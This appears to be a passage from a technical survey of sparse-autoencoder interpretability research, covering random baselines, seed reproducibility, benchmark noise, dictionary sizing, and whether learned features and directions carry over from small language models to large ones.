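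Ordinary training may also leave an SAE's write directions close to where they started. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its write directions had hardly turned. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder mainly learns to choose well among nearly random directions.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. The closest is an appendix to Chanin's benchmark audit, which damaged a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B in two ways. One version shuffled the write directions, so that each latent wrote along another latent's direction. The other used random read and write directions, with a threshold set to keep the number of active latents the same.

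| Version | Explanation score | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled write directions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Everything random | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

The completely random version scored lower than the original on all six tests Chanin ran, so the tests can detect a dictionary that has learned nothing. But explanation scores and probing did not reveal that every write direction was wrong. The random version also scored high enough that someone without the original for comparison could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

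### Language models with random weights

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each model's trained weights with its weights before training, and with random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing a token's embedding with a new random vector each time the token appeared.

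In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for noise were close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was clearer in small models such as Pythia-70M. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a one-layer transformer. Explanation scores may therefore be better evidence of learned structure in the small models that most searches use than in larger ones.

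A high score for a random model isn't necessarily the scorer's mistake. The residual stream still starts with the embedding of the current token, and random layers can preserve much of this information. For example, if an activation is a sum of feature vectors, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a sum of the same features along new directions:

W(f₁v₁ + f₂v₂) = f₁(Wv₁) + f₂(Wv₂)

An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "after" even in a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The latent's label will be accurate, but it will describe a pattern in the input text that the model's activations preserve.

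To look for more complex latents, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. A latent active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose with depth, while latents in random models stayed tied to a few tokens even in late layers. Entropy was also high when the input was noise, so it is useful as a sign of abstraction only alongside a good explanation score.

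### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order.

The researchers paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners, once using read directions and once using write directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. When they compared nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared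 30% of them.

Latents that appeared with more seeds tended to have better labels, but some unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to fragments of words. Someone looking for legal citations could therefore miss this latent if they trained with only one seed.

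Earlier results suggested much better repeatability. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to the choice between two seeds, and other work had found that SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between SAEs was higher with an L1 penalty or longer training, and lower with a larger dictionary or more active latents. Most of their experiments used MLP outputs. SAEs trained on the residual stream overlapped less in GPT-2 but not in Pythia.

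The latents that fail to reappear in another run may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, the unstable latents occupied a subspace that did reappear, so two runs can produce the same subspace with different axes within it.

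Repeatable directions can still be wrong, and even one that appears with all nine seeds can be a mixture of features. PCA returns the same mixed directions every time, and absorption and hedging can affect every run in the same way. TopK recovered the most features in the artificial data, but on real activations it is less repeatable than an L1 penalty. A direction that appears with only one seed needs more evidence.

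### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a larger dictionary divides the same features more finely or finds different ones. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error.

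If the error falls, the new latent represents something that the smaller SAE missed. If it rises, the two dictionaries probably both represent the same information, and the new latent should replace an old one rather than be added alongside it. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually reduced the error, while closer matches usually increased it. The larger dictionaries contained both new features and different versions of old ones.

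Those different versions weren't always finer. Some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which suggests that they were combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active for a blue square |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour and per shape | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 |

If a dictionary has enough latents, training for sparsity favours giving each combination of colour and shape its own latent, even when colour and shape are independent. Each latent would have an accurate label, such as "blue square", but none would represent blue on its own.

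Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the write directions of the first to find such combinations. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that training a larger SAE is unlikely to produce a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they aren't sure that such a list exists. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. By that standard, we can identify the most interpretable directions in layer 8 only for a given SAE size.

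### Which benchmarks separate good dictionaries from bad

Chanin audited six of the SAEBench tests in three ways. First, he ran each test five times on the same SAE with different seeds, so that any variation came from the test itself. He used that variation to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before the gap is unlikely to be noise. Second, he followed SAEs through training, during which a useful score should generally rise. Third, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial data and compared their scores with how closely their write directions matched the true features.

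The table includes spurious correlation removal (SCR), which measures whether removing a few latents can stop a probe from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender in a test of profession:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable gap | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | 0.65 (similar test, 4 latents) |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable |
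| Explanation score, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |

With 10 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference between TPP scores is larger than the score itself. With 500 removed, TPP and SCR both fell as training went on, which would mean training makes an SAE worse. SCR correlates reasonably well with true quality with 10 latents removed, but it still ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test.

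Probing on 113 tasks was the most reliable test. It separated very different SAEs well but similar ones poorly. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, only 7 of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance. Four of those measured reconstruction, two were versions of the 113-task probing test, and the last was RAVEL. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

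The explanation score, which wasn't among the seven, is stable across repeated tests of one SAE when averaged over 1,000 latents. With only 200 latents, Chanin's repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.01. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 latents but only one run, so their gap of 0.02 to 0.03 between trained and soft-frozen SAEs is too small to show much about whether the two differ.

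Chanin could check the explanation score and RAVEL only for noise and how they behaved during training, because artificial activations have no text to label or facts to edit. Both comparisons between SAEs used a single layer of Gemma 2 2B. He also measured noise on GPT-2 Small, where most tests were about as stable as on Gemma, but the standard deviation of SCR with 500 latents removed was 27% of its average.

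### The controls that a claim needs

To say that a method found the most interpretable directions in a model is to compare them with every alternative. At a minimum, the claim needs these controls:

1. Score random directions with the same text, sparsity, scorer and number of candidates. For an SAE, a frozen encoder is the appropriate baseline for claims about labels, and a frozen decoder for claims about effects. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines and reporting the gap on each test separately.
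2. Repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If its directions get equally good labels, the labels may describe only the text. Comparing each direction with a lookup table for the current token helps to identify the simplest cases.
3. Run the search with several seeds and more than one dictionary size, and report how many of the chosen directions reappear. This applies to ICA as well, because FastICA also starts from a random rotation.
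4. Compare any gap between methods with the noise of the test, using repeated runs. A gap of 0.01 in explanation score between two single runs doesn't show that one dictionary is better.
5. If the claim is that the model uses the directions, edit them and compare the effect with that of equally large edits along random directions.
6. Choose the best directions on one sample of text and score them on another. Suppose 1,000 directions all have a true score of 0.72 and the test has a standard deviation of 0.05. The winner will typically appear to score about 0.88, but on new text its expected score is 0.72.

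## What carries over from small models to large ones

Running all these controls is realistic mainly in small models. Bloom's twelve autoencoders for GPT-2 Small took about 36 hours to train in total, so training five copies of each with different seeds would take about a week. With larger models, researchers have had to limit the layers they cover or the seeds they train. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the earlier work with SAEs covered a single layer. The release covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but it includes extra random seeds at only four layers per model and for only one combination of dictionary size and sparsity.

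Some mechanisms found in small models also appear in larger ones. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Vanessa Bell" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Vanessa" again, they make "Bell" more likely. Researchers worked out how these heads work in two-layer models without MLP blocks, then found them in every larger model they looked at. Testing techniques on small models also takes little compute, though some techniques that work well in tiny models work less well in bigger ones.

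People who say that results "carry over" can mean any of three things:

- The method carries over if the same search, run on a larger model, finds directions of similar quality.
- The kinds of feature carry over if the larger model represents the same properties of text, such as being a legal citation.
- The particular directions carry over if there is a way to convert a vector from the small model into one that does the same job in the large model.

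A method, a feature or a direction might carry over from a small model to a large one, but evidence that one does is often weak evidence that the others do. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might work equally well on two models but find quite different features. Two models might also both represent legal citations, but along unrelated directions.

### The method at larger scale

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on much larger models than the ones they first tried. The 2023 comparison on Pythia-70M used a dictionary of 1,024 latents. By 2024, according to Paulo and colleagues, other teams had trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters.

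The recipe needed some changes, mostly to fix problems that small models also have. The Qwen team discarded activations of extreme length, which were especially common on the first token of a text, as they are in GPT-2. They also used Gao and colleagues' extra loss term to revive dead latents, and report that a negligible number remained in almost all their SAEs. McDougall and colleagues rescaled the activations at each layer before training, because their typical length can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers.

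The resulting latents can be used to correct a model's output. In one example in *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the latents by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. This is a single case, but others ran the same kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL.

It is less clear whether labels remain as good in larger models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its labelling method worked poorly on larger models, and suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. But the method labelled MLP neurons, and in larger models these may also respond to more unrelated things or have more complicated features. GPT-4 may also not have been good enough at explaining them. If the main reason is that the neurons are more polysemantic, SAE latents could avoid much of the problem.

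Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing scores were worse at distinguishing trained models from random ones when the models were large. The method may therefore work less well in a large model than in a small one, even if the latents score equally well in both.

A large release does not mean that its makers consider the method settled. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for studying jailbreaks and mismatches between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

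### How many latents a larger model needs

Anyone who moves a search to a larger model has to choose a new dictionary size. A GPT-2 Small dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 43 for each of the model's 768 dimensions. Keeping that ratio in a model with 8,192 dimensions would require about 350,000 latents.

That number is only a convention, because nobody seems to have shown that the number of features grows in proportion to the width of the residual stream. The number of directions that fit with only small overlaps grows much faster than the width, and how many of them a model uses presumably depends on its training text and how much it learned. Reconstruction error can't settle the question either, because a larger model might need more latents to reach the same error even if it has no more features. Its features might instead be more evenly spread in frequency or less linear.

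In practice, the ratio has varied by more than a factor of ten:

| Model | Dimensions | Latents | Latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 32,768 | 64 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 32,768 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16,384 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 16 |

The two most recent large suites differ in whether dictionary size grows with model width. The Qwen team used 16 latents per dimension in all their ordinary models, so wider models got larger dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues used the same set of dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to a million latents, for every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

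The width of the residual stream is a poor guide to how large a dictionary should be. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, the same as Qwen3-1.7B, but nearly 18 times as many parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters on each token. A fixed ratio of dictionary size to width would give both models dictionaries of the same size. The Qwen team trained a dictionary of that size for the larger model, but they also trained one four times as large to capture finer detail.

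Dictionary size matters for any comparison between models. Small dictionaries make hedging worse, and large ones make splitting and absorption worse. If a study uses 43 latents per dimension for GPT-2 Small and only 7 for Gemma 2 2B, a difference between the models' latents may come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

The number of latents per dimension also determines how large an SAE is relative to the layer it describes. With r latents per dimension, an SAE on a model with d dimensions has about 2rd² parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. A layer of a model built like GPT-2 has about 12d², so the SAE is about r/6 times as large as the layer, whatever the width. At 43 latents per dimension, it is about seven times as large. Going from 768 dimensions to 8,192 at that ratio increases a single SAE from 50 million parameters to 5.7 billion.

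Even at 16 latents per dimension, SAEs for all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B have about 54 billion parameters in total, twice as many as the model. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that few people outside industry could do research with a comprehensive suite of SAEs because of the cost of training one. Dictionaries that span several layers need even more resources. If latents at each layer can write to every later layer, the resources needed for a simple implementation grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made this growth roughly linear by skipping the inactive latents and splitting the weights across many devices.

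### Whether larger models have the same kinds of feature

Some of the best evidence that small and large models work alike comes from studies of circuits rather than directions. A circuit is a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks, with the connections between them, that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from a prompt with a different answer.

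One of their four tasks was indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In Pythia-160M, some heads respond to the repeated "John", others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" or makes "John" less likely. The researchers measured how much of the effect at each step came from the heads that were supposed to produce it. This share was generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the last step.

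Some details differed with model size. Unlike Pythia-160M, the larger models used a type of attention head that detects duplicate tokens. Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

Individual heads were much less stable than the procedure. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task because other heads took over. If a function can move from one head to another within a single model, its location in a small model is probably weak evidence of its location in a large one.

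This is only indirect evidence about directions, because two sets of heads could follow the same procedure while using quite different vectors to pass the information along. Tigges and colleagues hope to see their results confirmed with SAE latents. They also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of solutions. The Pythia models also share their architecture and training text, which made similarities more likely.

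In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis with SAE latents on three unrelated models. They looked for latents connected with narrativity, the degree to which a text reads like a story. They scored texts from 1 to 5 on the presence of characters, the ordering of events and world-building, and averaged the three scores. They then selected every latent whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with that average over 13,530 short texts. They ablated all the selected latents at once and measured how much the model's loss rose on 394 other texts that people had scored.

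| Model | Latents selected | Correlation of loss increase with narrativity | Same, for random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 695 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,529 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,211 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The way the researchers selected the latents partly guarantees this agreement. These latents are more active on stories, so ablating them changes the activations more on stories, which would tend to raise the loss more there whatever the latents represent. Ablating random latents doesn't control for this. A better comparison would change the activations on the same texts by the same amount, but along random directions.

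Some of the selected latents may also track something simpler than narrative. All three models had selected latents with labels about punctuation, and Gemma's had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. This could be because stories have shorter sentences and more full stops. But the earlier work on sentiment found that models store information about a whole clause on its punctuation, so a latent with that label could represent a summary of the story so far. The labels don't distinguish these possibilities.

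The effects on behaviour were less uniform. Ablating the latents made stories by both Gemma and Llama much less story-like, far more so than random ablations did. At choosing the right ending for a story, Gemma got worse in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but Llama got clearly worse only in English. So latents that pass the same selection test can play different roles in different models. The numbers of latents are not comparable across models, because three organisations trained the SAEs with different designs and text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training text for several public suites. The text differs between model families, and the Gemma and Qwen developers used private data.

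### Whether the directions line up

A direction in Pythia-70M has 512 entries and one in Pythia-160M has 768, so a vector from one model doesn't fit the other. Copying wouldn't work well even between models of equal width, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. The positions of directions relative to each other could still carry over. If the directions for days, months and seasons are arranged similarly in both models, a single conversion might work for all of them.

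Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models, and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
2. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, pairs whose top tokens have no word in common, and pairs that share a partner.
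3. Compare the arrangement of the paired write directions in the two models.
4. Shuffle the pairs and compare again, to see what score chance would give.

The comparison used two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, then finds weighted sums of those dimensions that correlate across the two models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of latents in each model, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

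Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer never matched significantly. The researchers also compared groups of latents for particular topics, using layers 3 and 5 of the two Pythia models and layers 12 and 14 of two generations of Gemma 2B:

| Topic | Pythia-70M and 160M | Shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Shuffled |
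|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Only the result for countries in Gemma could plausibly be due to chance. However, RSA gave far lower scores than SVCCA, such as 0.195 for the same two layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One likely reason is that SVCCA mostly ignores stretching. Suppose three features lie at (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The second is closer to the third than to the first. If another model stretches the first coordinate to three times its length, the second becomes closer to the first. RSA counts this as a difference, but a linear map can undo it. Park and colleagues point out that ordinary distances between activations have no special meaning, so the SVCCA score may be more relevant. The low RSA scores do mean that converting a direction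 between models would take more than a rotation.

The bigger limitation is that step 2 typically removed about 80% of the pairs, so the results describe only the parts of the two dictionaries that matched well enough to compare. The other latents may lack counterparts because the models differ, or just because SAEs are unreliable. Even two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds have many latents that don't match.

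Features can carry over between models without their arrangement. Lan and colleagues found that a set of paired latents could have an average activation correlation as high as 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. The paired latents responded to much the same tokens, but their write directions had almost no geometric similarity. Finding the "same" latent in a larger model therefore doesn't guarantee that a steering vector would still work after conversion. SVCCA scores measure similarity of arrangement, so researchers would still have to test the converted vector by intervening in the larger model.

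Directions seem to carry over when one model is a modified copy of another. To make SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took their SAEs for the base versions and trained them further on chat data. They cite earlier work in which most latents stayed interpretable after this kind of change and didn't need replacing. But a chat model starts from the base model's weights, while a larger model in the same family normally starts from new random weights.

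### What changes with size

Larger models may respond differently to the same intervention. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated linearly between the activations of two unrelated prompts after the first layer. At each point, they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final activation had moved. They did this for 1,000 pairs of prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

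In a model with random weights, the output changed at a nearly constant rate along the line. In trained models, it hardly changed near either end but changed sharply somewhere in between, and this change was steeper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which small changes have little effect on the output.

This is a problem for comparing ablation or steering results. Suppose moving 30% of the way towards another prompt changes a small model's output by 30% of the full difference, but a large model's by only 5%. A researcher who tested only that strength would conclude that the direction matters less in the large model, when reaching the boundary may just take a stronger push. Testing several strengths would reveal this. Similar regions appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. That exception matters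 because many published tests of SAEs use Gemma 2 2B.

The evidence that outliers grow with size is more mixed. Dettmers found them in large transformers, but Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held as much of the variance in GPT-2 as in Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than 60 times as large. Among the models in Qwen-Scope, extreme activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, not in the largest models. Training details may matter as much as size.

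Small models lack some abilities entirely. Pythia-70M never learns indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small represents the days of the week in a circle but does no better than chance at weekday arithmetic. Liu and colleagues had to leave GPT-2 Small out of their story-writing tests because it couldn't write coherently, and out of their question-answering tests because it scored near chance. A small model can still have directions related to an ability it lacks, but there is no behaviour to test them on.

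It is just as risky to assume that structure found in a large model also exists in a small one. Lan and colleagues describe a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which latents for related concepts had nearby directions, with a cluster for diseases that contained smaller clusters for particular ones, such as flu. GPT-2 Small may have a direction for disease but none as specific as flu. Or it may have the more specific directions, but the dictionary used to find them is too small to separate them. Researchers would need to check with dictionaries of several sizes before assuming that the small model has the same structure as the large one.

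### Why the clearest directions may mislead

Researchers tend to present the clearest directions they find, and in a small model those often respond to common tokens or surface forms. Most of the GPT-2 Small directions in Liu and Han's audit did so, and OpenAI found something similar among its best-explained neurons.

Directions that track a single word, such as "after", are the most likely to have a counterpart in another model. Any model with a similar vocabulary has to distinguish "after" from "water", and even a model with random weights preserves the difference. Finding an "after" direction in both GPT-2 Small and Llama is therefore weak evidence that the two have learned similar things.

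A single rate of transfer can therefore be very misleading. Here are some invented numbers for 1,000 clear directions from a small model:

| Type of direction | Number in the small model | Share with a counterpart in the large model | Counterparts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects particular tokens | 700 | 95% | 665 |
| Depends on context | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 78.5% | 785 |

Reporting that 79% of directions carry over would be accurate, but it would hide that most of the context-dependent ones don't. It would also leave out what only the large model represents. If the large model has 10,000 clear directions, the 785 with counterparts in the small model are less than 8% of them. A study should therefore report both the share of the small model's directions that carry over and the share of the large model's directions that have counterparts in the small one.

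The choice of tasks introduces the same bias. Researchers can compare circuits only on tasks that the small model can do, which are likely to be the simplest ones. Lan and colleagues also required paired latents to share a top word, which favours features tied to particular words, although removing punctuation has the opposite effect.

### A test of transfer

None of these studies isolates the effect of size. The ones that compare different families also change the training text and the dictionaries, while the circuit study keeps to one family but doesn't examine directions. A better test would use several Pythia models, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and hold the other likely causes fixed:

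| Possible cause of a difference | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|
| Training text and vocabulary | Use one family whose models all learned from the same text |
| Depth | Compare layers at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model |
| Dictionary training | Use the same SAE design, text and number of tokens |
| Dictionary size | Run everything twice, with 32,768 latents in every model and with 16 per dimension |
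| Scoring | Use the same passages, scoring model and instructions throughout |

Matching layers by relative depth seems reasonable, because layers 2 and 3 of the six in Pythia-70M were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve in Pythia-160M. If the two rules for dictionary size give different results, those results depend on the dictionaries at least as much as on the models.

The researchers should choose latents from the smallest model before looking at the others, and sample them from every level of explanation score. They would use a lookup table for the current token to sort these into token detectors and context-dependent latents. For each latent, they would use one body of text to find the latent in the larger model whose activations correlate with it most, then score the match on another. To test whether the kind of feature carries over, they would apply the small model's label,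 unchanged, to the matching latent in the large one, because a new label could hide a change of meaning.

The results need a lower and an upper baseline. Repeating the search on a randomly initialised copy of the large model would give the lower one. Training a second SAE on the small model with a different seed would give the upper one. Suppose 40% of the small model's latents have a close match in that second SAE and 30% have one in the large model. Moving to the larger model would then have lost only 10 points more than changing the seed did, which makes 30% a better result than it seems when compared with a perfect score.

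To test whether the directions carry over, researchers can fit a linear map from the small model's write directions to the matching directions in the larger model, then check how well it predicts pairs left out of the fit. They need to fit the map on many more pairs than the small model has dimensions. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, and with fewer pairs than that, some linear map will usually fit all of them exactly, even if the directions were paired at random.

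The last step is to add the predicted vectors to the large model's activations. The comparison should include the large model's own write directions and random vectors, with all vectors equal in length at each of several strengths, to allow for stable regions. Indirect object identification would be a suitable task, since every Pythia model in the test can do it. If a predicted vector changes the answer nearly as much as the model's own direction does, that would be good evidence that the direction carried over.

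Results from Pythia alone might not apply to other model families. Gemma 3 would be a convenient second case because Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries of the same sizes at these four depths for all five models. However, we can be less sure that those models were all trained on the same text, so a failure to transfer would be harder to attribute to size.
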